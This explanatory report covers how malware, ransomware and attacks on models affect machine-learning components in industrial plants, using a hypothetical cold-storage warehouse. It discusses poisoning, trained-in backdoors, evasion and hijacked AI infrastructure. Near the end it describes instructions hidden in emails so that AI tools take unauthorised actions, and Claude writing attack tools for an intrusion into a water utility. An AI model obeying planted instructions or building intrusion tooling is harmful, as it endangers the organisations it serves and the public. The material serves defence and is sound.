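# Malware and ransomware in AI-enabled industrial systems: how ordinary intrusions disrupt machine-learning components

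## Where machine learning sits in an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as bottling lines, refineries, water-treatment works and electricity substations. It differs from office information technology (IT) mainly in that a fault can have physical consequences, such as a spoiled batch, a flooded basement or an injury. Machine learning is software that derives its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. Some plants have added it to their OT to forecast demand, inspect products, detect faults and adjust machines.

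The models run on ordinary servers, read from ordinary databases and send their results over ordinary network links, all of which malware and ransomware can reach. An intruder can therefore stop a model, corrupt it, copy it or use its server to reach the machinery, sometimes without knowing the model exists.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) defines an AI-enabled OT system as any OT system or network with at least one AI component. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Under this definition, a single fault-prediction model on one server makes the whole plant network an AI-enabled OT system.

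### The parts of a plant

A hypothetical cold-storage warehouse has nearly every component this section describes. It keeps frozen food at about −20 °C, and its compressors pump refrigerant through pipes to carry heat out of the rooms.

Sensors and actuators form the bottom layer of the plant. The sensors include thermometers in each room, pressure gauges on the pipes and vibration sensors on the compressors. The actuators are the valves, fans and motor drives that change something physical. A controller connects the two. It is an industrial computer, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), that runs a short program many times a second to read the sensors, compare the readings with target values (setpoints) and adjust the actuators. If a room is warmer than its setpoint, the controller increases the cooling. It doesn't need a machine-learning model to do this, and it will normally keep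 running with its last setpoints if the computers above it go down.

A supervisory system above the controllers collects readings from all of them, raises alarms and passes commands back down. Engineers call it SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) or, typically within a single plant, a distributed control system. Staff monitor the process and change setpoints on operator screens, also called human-machine interfaces. The readings also go to the historian, a database that stores them over months and years. Plants bought historians for reports and fault-finding, but machine-learning projects need the same records more than anything else.

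The safety system is separate from these components. It is designed to bring the process to a safe state when something passes a limit, whatever the rest of the plant is doing. In the warehouse, it is a trip that cuts power to a compressor when refrigerant pressure goes above a fixed value. The trip has its own pressure sensor and wiring, and it contains no machine learning. Whether it contains "AI" depends on the definition. CISA counts "a class of safety instrumented systems" as non-machine-learning AI, along with the simple step-by-step logic that controllers have run for decades.

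The warehouse has three models:

- The demand model forecasts how much cooling the rooms will need over the next day and proposes compressor settings, so that the warehouse can do more of its chilling while electricity is cheap.
- The fault model predicts compressor faults from vibration, temperature and motor current.
- The anomaly detector, a model of normal plant behaviour, raises an alarm when readings depart from it.

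All three run on virtual servers, and so does the historian. These servers share one physical machine, which is divided up by software called a hypervisor. This arrangement is cheap and common, but it means all four can fail together.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers usually describe where equipment sits by its level in the Purdue model, which divides a company's networks into layers, from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. CISA still considers the model widely accepted and uses it to classify where AI appears. The last column of the table below adds the warehouse.

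| Level | Typical equipment | AI uses that CISA lists | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and identifying deviations | Thermometers, pressure gauges, valves, compressor motors |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Room and compressor controllers, with no model in them |
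| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Supervisory server and operator screens |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems (software that schedules and tracks production) | Predictive maintenance from historian data; recommendations to operators | Historian, demand model, fault model, anomaly detector |
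| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection | Delivery bookings, electricity contracts |

Predictive models trained on plant data typically belong to levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically belong to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. The agencies describe these uses as "established and potential", so the table includes places where models could be used but may not be yet.

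It is also a map of functions, which need not match physical locations. A maintenance model that belongs to level 3 on paper may run in a supplier's data centre, in which case sensor data has to leave the plant to reach it. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and CISA notes that these may need an internet connection to work. Manufacturers that use AI usually get it from outside suppliers. *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter on the European Union by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that in 2024 about 6% of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf commercial AI and just over 4% used commercial or open-source AI that they had adapted themselves. About 3% had an outside provider develop their AI, and fewer than 2% built their own. Tailoring a system to one plant can involve giving the supplier that plant's sensitive data for training.

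### From a sensor reading to an action

At two in the afternoon, a thermometer in one of the cold rooms produces a small electrical signal. The controller converts it to a temperature of −19.4 °C, which is slightly above the setpoint, and increases the cooling a little, all without input from a machine-learning model.

Within seconds, the supervisory system fetches the thermometer's reading and displays it on the operator's screen. The historian stores the reading with a timestamp and a tag that identifies the thermometer.

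Training takes place some weeks later. A program extracts two years of readings from the historian, including the −19.4, and joins them to weather records and delivery bookings. Somebody has to clean the combined data, because sensors drift and fail and engineers rename tags. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model's forecasts for past days are as close as possible to the cooling the warehouse needed on those days. The usual measure of closeness is the average squared gap between the two. Engineers keep back some weeks of data to test the model, since a model can fit its training data very well and still forecast badly.

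Machine-learning methods and their problems vary by task. For energy forecasting, the OECD lists recurrent neural networks, which process readings in sequence, and older regression methods. Common problems are missing data and outside influences such as weather. A fault model can learn from past breakdowns to estimate the time until the next one, but breakdowns are rare, and a well-run plant may have only a handful on record. An anomaly detector avoids this problem because it needs only examples of normal operation. However, its alarms are less specific, so a person has to find out what is unusual.

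Training produces a file that holds the model's parameters and usually the settings for scaling its inputs. This file is stored on disk like any other. A prediction service loads it into memory and then, for example every 15 minutes, takes the latest readings from the historian, prepares them as the training program did and computes a forecast. The demand model therefore uses the −19.4 reading twice, within minutes as a live input and much later as training data. Someone who can alter readings in the historian can affect both uses.

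In the last step, the operator's screen shows the model's proposal to run the second compressor harder from two in the morning. The operator accepts it, the supervisory system sends the new setpoint to the controller, the motor speeds up and the room cools. The historian stores the new thermometer readings, which are eventually used to retrain the model, so the model's past proposals affect its later training data.

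The machine-learning component includes everything along this path. The trained model file may be the smallest item, and it cannot work without the data feeds, stored data, software and servers.

### Inform, recommend, write

The harm a wrong or hostile output can do depends on how the plant uses it. The plant may show the output to staff as information, treat it as a recommendation that an operator must approve, or send it directly to a controller.

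The warehouse's fault model and anomaly detector only provide information. CISA describes a similar case, a fictional system meant to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk the agencies list is modest. If the predictions are bad, the company may replace equipment too early. Another of their examples is a maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. Such systems can still cause harm through the people who rely on them. The agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical safety information that the AI fails to flag.

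The demand model makes recommendations, which an operator approves or rejects. This review protects against bad recommendations as long as the operator can tell them from good ones. That is harder when the model's reasoning is opaque, and probably harder still after several hundred sensible recommendations in a row.

Some models write directly to the control system. The OECD gives the examples of systems that adjust injection pressure or welding temperature in near real time, where waiting for a person to approve each change would defeat the purpose. CISA calls AI that influences control directly "active" and urges caution with it, as "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". A model that may move one setpoint between two fixed limits poses much less risk than one that may update a controller's program. The security-training organisation SANS put a more exposed version,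 cloud-connected AI with "write-back access to control systems", on the programme for *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), its October 2026 session on new survey data.

A model's powers depend on how it is connected to the plant. The warehouse's demand model would compute the same numbers if the owner connected its output straight to the compressor controllers, and an engineer might make that change in an afternoon. Few organisations seem to keep track of which AI decisions can affect their operations. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents to a Takepoint Research survey had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI-driven decisions that could reach the physical process, the safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which sponsored the survey, sell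 protection for such systems, so the figure calls for some caution, but the true share would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

### How widely industry uses it

Estimates of AI use in manufacturing vary widely depending on what they count. Polozova and Salikhov (2026), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in EU Industry*, used data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and found that 17.27% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 10.57% in 2024. This figure includes AI used in any department, so a firm whose marketing staff use it to write product descriptions counts the same as one that uses a model to adjust its furnaces.

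The share of manufacturers using AI in operations is much lower. In 2024, 2.8% of EU manufacturers used AI to optimise production processes, a category that includes predictive maintenance and quality control, according to the OECD chapter in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share was 10.7% among petroleum firms and 7.6% among pharmaceutical firms. About a quarter of the manufacturers that used any AI used it in production. If that fraction held in 2025, the share would now be around 4.5%, though this is an extrapolation rather than a measured figure.

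These are counts of firms, and larger firms adopt AI more often, so the share of industrial output that passes through AI-enabled plants is presumably higher. Surveys of enthusiasts give even higher figures. In the *Survey* (2026) by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, a US trade body, 66% of responding manufacturers used machine learning and 76% used vision systems, but these respondents had chosen to answer a questionnaire about smart factories, so they are a poor guide to the average workshop.

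### Malware, ransomware and what security protects

Malware is software written or deployed to damage a computer, spy on it or control it without the owner's consent. Ransomware is malware that makes files or whole machines unusable, nearly always by encrypting them, so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy data first and threaten to publish it. Neither definition depends on what the computer is for, and a program that encrypts every file it can reach will encrypt the demand model's parameters along with everything else.

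Security specialists sort the damage by the property that the owner loses. CISA takes its definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at information. The warehouse loses it when an intruder copies two years of historian data.
- Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed information. It goes when someone edits the stored readings or swaps the model file.
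- Availability means timely and reliable access. It goes when ransomware locks the server that makes the forecasts.

In a plant, "safety" is distinct from security and means freedom from conditions that can injure people or damage equipment, property or the environment. A security failure need not cause a safety failure. If the warehouse's server stops working, the controllers keep the rooms cold on their last setpoints and the pressure trip still works, so the likely result is a higher electricity bill. The effect of lost integrity is harder to judge, because a forecast made from altered data looks like any other on the operator's screen.

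## What separates an ordinary intrusion from an attack on a model

A conventional intrusion is unauthorised access gained through a software flaw, stolen credentials or deception, whether or not the target uses AI. A model-specific attack exploits what a model has learned or how it learns. One incident can include both, because an attacker can use an intrusion to get in and then do harm by attacking the model.

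Two questions sort most cases:

- Does the attack exploit a flaw in software, credentials or people, or does it exploit the model's learned behaviour?
- Must the attacker know anything about the model for the attack to work?

Ransomware on the cold-storage warehouse's shared server exploits a weakness in the server, and the attackers needn't know that a demand model runs there. Someone who nudges vibration readings until the fault model misses a failing bearing exploits the boundary the model has learned between healthy and faulty compressors, and has to know at least roughly where that boundary lies.

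The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes nearly the same distinction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its taxonomy of attacks on AI, covers attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to older cybersecurity taxonomies, but notes that many AI systems are vulnerable to both.

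### Poisoning, evasion and extraction

Poisoning happens during training. An attacker can add or alter training examples, or change the model's parameters directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything or change its output only in a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a response that the attacker trains into the model and later triggers by including a particular pattern in the live input. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial plants, where engineers often retrain attack detectors on recent operating data because the equipment drifts. If an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, the detector can learn to treat them as normal and miss the real attack later.

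In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model and leaves the model itself unaltered. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the usual mathematical form. Let x be the true input, such as the last hour of vibration readings, f the model and y the correct output. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. The first condition limits the size of the change to ε, which keeps it inconspicuous, and the second requires the model to get the answer wrong.

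How hard a model is to attack depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model and can calculate which small input changes move its output most. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries. The warehouse's demand model makes one forecast every 15 minutes, so collecting 1,000 outputs would take more than ten days unless the attacker could query the prediction service directly.

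Model extraction uses a model's answers to work out its design or parameters, or to build an imitation that performs about as well. It is often a step towards evasion, because a copy gives the attacker something close to white-box knowledge. An intruder with direct access to the model file does not need to extract the model through queries, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. A competitor could therefore obtain the warehouse's fault model through a model-specific attack or by stealing the file.

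### Six hard cases

| Case | What the attack exploits | What the attacker must know about the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | Access to the disk | Nothing | Conventional |
| Replacing the model file with another | Write access, and a service that loads any file with the right name | The format of its inputs and outputs | Conventional, unless the new model has a trained-in backdoor |
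| Changing training labels with a stolen password | The password, then the way the model learns | What the labels are for | Both |
| Replaying recorded normal readings | Trust in the data feed | Nothing | Conventional |
| Computing false readings against a copied model | The boundaries the model has learned | Nearly everything | Model-specific |
| Using up the processors the model runs on | Access to the server | Nothing | Conventional, unless the attacker crafts inputs that slow the model down |

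Ransomware encrypts a demand model the same way it encrypts any other file. The model may be the most valuable file on the server, but that affects only how much damage the encryption does.

Suppose an intruder overwrites the fault model with one that always reports healthy compressors. This could count as model poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues define as modifying a trained model to give it malicious functions. But a three-line program with no machine learning would have worked just as well if it accepted the same inputs. The weakness is in the prediction service, which loads the file without checking where it came from. A replacement that works properly until a certain vibration pattern appears is different, because the attacker has trained that response into the parameters, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

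The fault model learns from maintenance records in which engineers have marked the periods that led up to a breakdown. If an intruder uses an engineer's password to mark those periods as healthy, the model will miss the warning signs after its next retraining. This attack, called label flipping, does not require access to the model's parameters. Ruining a model's overall performance can take a large share of false labels, but the warehouse has only a handful of breakdowns on record, so a few changes could remove most of the examples that matter. The incident is both an ordinary intrusion and an attack on the model, because the intruder gets in with a password and does harm through what the model learns. Someone who scrambled the same records without any model in mind would have committed ordinary sabotage, even if the model got worse.

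The best-known case of malware replaying old readings is Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010 and targeted Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) says its goal was to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the people running the equipment. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attack routines. The more complex one took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure and cut the legitimate program off from its electrical inputs and outputs. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Stuxnet* (2020), the malware recorded the incoming signals once a second for 21 seconds, then replayed the recording so that operators would see a normal process.

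None of this relied on a machine-learning model. The same trick is harder to classify in the warehouse, where the anomaly detector would read the recording and raise no alarm. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, defines evasion broadly enough to include it, since the attacker is passing off malicious input as legitimate operating data. A narrower definition that excludes it is more useful. The detector's output is correct for the readings it received, because those readings came from a plant running normally. The replay would fool a human operator or a simple threshold alarm just as well, and the attacker needn't know that the detector exists. It becomes evasion in the narrower sense if the attacker tailors the recording to the detector, for example by adding random variation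 because the model would otherwise flag a pattern that repeats exactly every 21 seconds.

An attacker can copy the anomaly detector and search offline for false readings that would hide a rise in refrigerant pressure while keeping the detector's score below the alarm level. This is white-box evasion, although copying the file and getting the false readings into the data feed are still conventional steps. The readings must also be physically plausible, since pressure, temperature and motor current tend to move together. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in network security, where methods developed for images often produce inputs that could not occur.

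Attacks that use up a model server's processors can be ordinary intrusions or attacks on the model. Intruders who mine cryptocurrency on the server, as some did in the ShadowRay campaigns, could use any other fast machine. Flooding the prediction service with ordinary requests is also a conventional attack. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker crafts inputs that make the model do more computation per request. This attack is model-specific, even though it requires only the ability to send queries. It is unlikely to work on a simple regression model, which does about the same arithmetic for every input.

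### Why MITRE keeps several catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour called ATT&CK. It lists tactics, which are the intruder's goals, and techniques, which are the means of reaching them. One part, ATT&CK for Enterprise, covers ordinary IT. After attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, MITRE's researchers checked how well the Enterprise catalogue described attacks on control systems. *MITRE ATT&CK® for Industrial Control Systems* (Alexander, Belisle and Steele, 2020) reports that it described the early stages well and the later ones not at all. For instance, it already described how the malware Industroyer scanned networks, but the commands Industroyer could send directly to a substation's switches and circuit breakers were outside its scope. MITRE therefore made a separate catalogue for industrial control systems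 (ICS), which focuses mainly on levels 0 to 2 of the Purdue model.

MITRE made ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI, for a similar reason. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call traditional cybersecurity models essential but say they miss some of the attack paths AI creates. But ATLAS borrows heavily from ATT&CK. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, 14 of the catalogue's 16 tactics came from ATT&CK's Enterprise catalogue. Both catalogues list the use of stolen accounts, and the ATLAS entry, as copied by PromptRiskDB, notes that such accounts may let an intruder overwrite AI files. A technique can therefore appear in ATLAS without being model-specific in the sense used here.

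An incident can belong in several catalogues because each entry describes a single step. MITRE ATT&CK records Stuxnet under both Enterprise and ICS techniques, and its spread by removable drive appears in each. In the warehouse, an intruder might log in with a stolen password, flip the fault model's labels and then change a compressor's setpoint. The login belongs in Enterprise, the label change in ATLAS and the setpoint change in ICS. The replay case also fits this scheme, since MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an ICS entry, already mentions false data reaching business analysis software as well as operators.

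Plant models may get less attention than this coverage suggests. The warehouse runs its models at level 3, above the levels the ICS catalogue mainly covers. Cunningham and Dotter report that recent work on ATLAS expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents.

### What changes in practice

If the warehouse's fault model misses a failing compressor, an attacker may have swapped the model file, flipped the training labels or falsified the live readings. The error may also have occurred without an attack.

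Security staff would normally investigate first. They look for unfamiliar logins, malware and odd network traffic, and they compare the model file with a trusted copy. If a trusted copy exists, that comparison exposes a swapped file within minutes. File dates are weaker evidence, since Stuxnet gave its driver files the dates of legitimate ones. Comparing files can't reveal poisoned training data, because the plant's own training program produced the model file and every copy has the same fault.

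Finding poisoned data takes someone who understands the model, working with someone who understands the compressors. They might check the labels against the paper work orders. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in routine performance measures, but poisoning aimed at a few cases is much harder to defend against. They also describe poison forensics, which traces an attack's effect on the deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

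If the labels are sound, the evidence may be in the live readings. Process engineers can compare the historian's records with readings from an instrument the intruder couldn't reach, such as the separate pressure sensor on the warehouse's safety trip. This check works for both replayed and computed readings, but only where a second sensor measures the same quantity.

The right repair also depends on the cause. If someone encrypted or replaced the file, the plant can restore a backup and close the route the intruder used. If someone flipped the labels, a backup helps only if it predates the change, and retraining will bring the fault back unless someone corrects the labels first. After evasion, restoring a backup doesn't help because the restored model has the same weakness. The plant can make a conventional repair by shutting the attacker out of the data feed. It can also make the model harder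 to fool through adversarial training, which adds crafted inputs with their correct labels to the training data but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't harden their models against attack and should work on the security of the surrounding systems instead. They compare a normal model with accuracy A to a hardened model whose accuracy is lower by z, and let p be the fraction of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that none fools the hardened one, which still makes its ordinary errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models break even at z = A × p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, even before counting the extra cost of training.

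Some errors cost a plant more than others, and an attacker will choose an expensive one. If a hostile error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning puts the break-even loss at about 48 percentage points. But this assumes that 1% of inputs are hostile, which is a very high rate for a fault model that outsiders can't normally reach. At one hostile input in 10,000, the break-even loss falls back to about 0.9 points.

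## How intruders reach the servers that run the models

Hostile inputs stay rare only while outsiders can't reach a model or its data. The cold-storage warehouse's prediction service doesn't accept connections from the internet, so an intruder has to enter the company's network elsewhere and then reach the physical machine that runs both the models and the historian. Most of the routes exist whether or not a plant uses machine learning, but machine-learning software adds a few more. AI tools have also made intrusion in general much easier.

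### Ways in from outside

Some equipment has to face the internet, including firewalls and the gateways for virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links staff use to connect from home. These devices accept traffic from anywhere, so a flaw in one can let an intruder in without a password. When a manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers try to use the flaw before customers install it. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the OT security company's yearly review, describes a group that Dragos calls Sylvanite, which specialises in this. It breaks in through devices at the network's edge and passes the access on to others. In one case Dragos observed, it passed access to Voltzite, a group that has searched engineers' workstations for information about the conditions that make a process stop.

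Industrial devices can sometimes be reached from the internet too, for instance because an engineer wanted to check a pump from home. Dragos reports that a group called Kamacite surveyed operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways in the United States between March and July 2025. Dragos holds the group partly responsible for the power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* (2026), an article on the same review, reports that intruders most often entered through remote-access portals and virtualisation services, frequently with a real user's login. They get logins by sending phishing messages that trick people into giving up their passwords, by using malware that collects saved passwords, or by buying access from brokers.

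Stolen logins for a VPN or a jump host (a computer that staff must go through to reach the plant network) played a part in 73% of all the incidents that Dragos, which sells OT security, has responded to. Its cases come from companies that called it in, so the share among all plants may be different. The figure also doesn't show whether intruders first got in with the login or picked it up later. Stolen logins appeal to intruders whether or not a plant is a Dragos customer, because whoever uses one looks like an employee starting work.

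Intruders can also trick staff into giving them access. A caller who claims to be from the IT department may talk an operator into reading out a login code or installing a remote-support program. A caller may also pose as an operator who has lost a phone and persuade the real help desk to reset the account. Night shifts and visiting contractors make such stories easy to believe. Dragos describes a slower deception by a group it calls Pyroxene, whose members pose as recruiters on LinkedIn to win the trust of people who work in industrial operations. Some of these campaigns last for years.

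Intruders can also get in through suppliers' connections. The manufacturer of the warehouse's compressors might have a permanent remote link for maintenance, and a company that builds demand models might have another to collect historian data and deliver new model files. The warehouse then depends on the security of both suppliers. An intruder who breaks into a supplier with 50 customers may find 50 such links that the customers' firewalls already allow.

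### From the office network to the model server

An intruder who logs in as an operator usually starts in the office network, one or two Purdue levels above the warehouse's models, with only that operator's permissions. The next target is often the identity server, in many companies Microsoft's Active Directory, which checks passwords and determines who may use which machine. Someone with administrator rights there can create accounts, reset passwords and log in to any computer that relies on it. If the plant's servers rely on it too, the intruder can move from the office network to those servers with a valid login.

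The warehouse's training program and prediction service also have accounts, each with a password for the historian. Nobody types these passwords in, so they tend to sit in a settings file, sometimes unchanged for years. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, lists such accounts among attackers' targets because their use blends in with normal business. For example, if a training program copies two years of readings every month, an extra copy made by an intruder using its account is hard to notice.

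Hypervisors attract intruders because one login can give access to many servers. Infosecurity Magazine recounts a case from Dragos in which a criminal used stolen VPN access to reach a hypervisor close to an industrial network, then ran ransomware on the virtual machines that supported the SCADA system. The criminal never touched the devices that control the equipment, but operators could not see or command the process until staff rebuilt the servers. In the warehouse, an intruder who took the same steps would reach the historian and all three models.

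Good separation between IT and OT, where the network allows only the connections the plant needs, would make these steps harder. Dragos found poor separation in 81% of its assessments. The company has an interest in finding problems and sets the standard for "poor", so this figure may be too high. But firms that pay for an assessment probably care more about security than those that don't, so the average plant could be worse.

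Machine learning gives plants new reasons to connect their networks. To train the warehouse's demand model on delivery bookings as well as temperatures, somebody had to open a path between the office network and the historian. This adds little risk if the rule governing that path lets the training program fetch bookings and nothing else, but a rule that lets any office computer query the historian exposes the training data to everyone on the office network.

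Intruders often have plenty of time to find such paths. In 56% of Dragos' penetration tests (authorised trial attacks), the testers misused the target's own administration tools without setting off an alert. Ransomware groups attack an average of 42 days after entering an OT environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A model that retrains monthly would retrain at least once in that time.

### Management interfaces left open

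Much machine-learning software is designed on the assumption that everyone who can reach it is allowed to use it. This is convenient in a research laboratory where a dozen colleagues share a few machines, but dangerous on a network that strangers can reach, because the software is built to run whatever code its users send.

The best-documented example is Ray, an open-source framework that spreads large computing jobs over many machines and that companies use to train and run models. Users submit jobs through a web interface that requires no login, and a job can be any program. According to VentureBeat, Anyscale, which maintains Ray, calls this "an expected behavior and a product feature" and holds that the owner's network should keep strangers out. Security researchers still registered it as a vulnerability, but many scanning tools did not flag it because Anyscale disputed the entry.

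The security company Oligo made the first campaign public in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. Attackers had been using the open interface for seven months. Oligo found hundreds of hijacked clusters (groups of machines that work together), most of which the attackers were using to mine cryptocurrency. The machines also gave access to passwords, cloud accounts and production databases. Some held login tokens for Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. The attackers could have used these tokens to overwrite the owners' models.

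Other attackers used the same flaw in a second campaign. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that Oligo found it in early November 2025 and that it may have begun in September 2024. After reaching one machine, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to send their program to every other machine in the cluster. They limited their mining to about 60% of the processing power so that owners would be less likely to notice, and they often shut down rival miners and the owners' jobs. On 5 November, the code-hosting site GitLab removed the repository that distributed the malware, but by 10 November the attackers had a new one on GitHub.

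Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some are honeypots, decoys that researchers run to attract attackers, so the number of real targets is smaller. Many of the others belong to startups, research laboratories and cloud-hosted AI projects. Neither campaign is known to have hit an industrial plant. A firewall at the edge of a plant's network protects such an interface from outsiders, but an intruder who has already entered with a stolen VPN login could use it just as the attackers did. If someone ran a miner on the warehouse's server, the demand forecasts could arrive late even though the model was unchanged.

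In August 2026, Microsoft described three intrusions into other AI software:

- LiteLLM passes requests from a company's applications to language models from several providers, so it stores the keys to all those accounts. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruders came in through its exposed interface. Two published flaws would fit, one that lets a logged-in user run commands and another that can bypass the login. The intruders collected keys and passwords from the running program, then used one of the passwords to copy more keys from its database. They also set up cryptocurrency mining and installed a login key of their own so that they could return.
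- RAGFlow lets a language model answer questions from a company's documents. The first trace was a request in which the server fetched a web address that the attackers had supplied, probably to test whether it would. Several days later they ran code on it. They changed the application so that it loaded a hidden program at startup, which copied the keys that users entered for language-model services. Microsoft saw no mining here and has low confidence about which flaw let them run the code.
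- Kestra runs scheduled workflows. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruders used a flaw that let them skip the login. They then created a workflow that ran their commands, which is what Kestra is for. From there they read the settings of other software on the same machine, where passwords are common, and started a miner.

Microsoft doesn't identify the victims or their industries, so these cases can't count as attacks on plants. LiteLLM and RAGFlow serve language models, which plants mostly use at levels 4 and 5. Kestra, a workflow tool, is closer to the warehouse's situation. A plant could use such a tool to extract historian data and retrain its models every month. The tool would then hold the historian's password and could replace the model file. Microsoft reports theft of keys and computing power, with no sign that anyone altered a model.

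Rockwell Automation's advisory *FactoryTalk® Analytics™ LogixAI® Exposed Redis DB* (September 2025) describes a flaw, not an intrusion, in a product that lets engineers run predictive models directly inside the company's Logix industrial controllers. Versions 3.00 and 3.01 came with a database whose permissions were too broad. An attacker on the internal network could read sensitive data from it and possibly change that data. Rockwell found the problem in its own routine testing, rated its severity 8.8 out of 10 and corrected it in version 3.02.

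CISA's *Rockwell Automation Analytics LogixAI*, the US government's version of the advisory, lists the product as in use worldwide in critical manufacturing and reports no known attacks on the flaw. An attacker would have to be on an adjacent network and could not exploit the flaw directly from the internet. That is less reassuring for the 81% in Dragos' assessments that lacked well-separated networks. The severity score is based on an attacker being able to do serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Whether that harm could extend to a model's output depends on what the database stored, which neither advisory specifies.

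### Model files, reused names and packages

An intruder can also hide malicious code in a model file that the plant brings in itself. Python, the programming language used for most machine learning, has a common storage format called pickle that saves an object with instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can include any command, so loading a pickle file amounts to running a program. A hidden command would run with the prediction service's permissions before the model made its first forecast, and the model might still work perfectly afterward. This is a conventional attack because it would work regardless of which model the file contained. Newer formats that store only numbers remove this risk, but the numbers themselves could still contain a backdoor.

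Developers often download a model by name. On Hugging Face, the name consists of the author's account name and the model's title. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an author deletes an account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model under the old title. Programs that refer to the model by name will then fetch the replacement.

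Owners may get no warning. If the author deleted the account, downloads fail and somebody will probably look into it. But if the author first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests there and downloads keep working. When a stranger registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same request returns the stranger's model.

Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that offered Hugging Face models in their catalogues. The researchers registered abandoned names and uploaded models with hidden code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code ran and gave them access to each model's computing environment. On Google's platform this was a container, an isolated software environment, with limited permissions. They also found thousands of open-source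 projects that referred to models whose names a stranger could claim. The researchers removed their code after the demonstration, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared.

This route matters more for plant models that are adapted from public ones. The warehouse trains its demand model from scratch on its own historian data, so an intruder has no outside author to impersonate. A factory that inspects welds by camera is more likely to start with a public image model and adapt it using a few thousand of its own pictures.

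Both plants depend on packages, the ready-made code that nearly all machine-learning programs build on. Installing one package can bring in dozens of others, and an attacker needs to corrupt only one. In December 2022, the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, warned that someone had uploaded a malicious package to Python's public repository under the same name as one of PyTorch's own components. For several days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the false component, which collected files and login keys and sent them off the machine. The attack wasn't aimed specifically at industry. A plant that installed its software once and never updated it would have avoided the malicious package, but it would also have missed every security fix since.

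Attackers can also target a model before the intrusion. The FBI warns that they can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer tickets so that an AI tool that reads them takes an unauthorised action. This threatens the office network first, where an assistant with access to supplier invoices might also have access to much more.

### Cheaper intrusions

In January 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude wrote and kept improving a 17,000-line set of attack tools. The tools used techniques that were already public, and Dragos, which analysed the case, judged that they were neither novel nor especially sophisticated, but that AI had cut their development time from days or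 weeks to hours.

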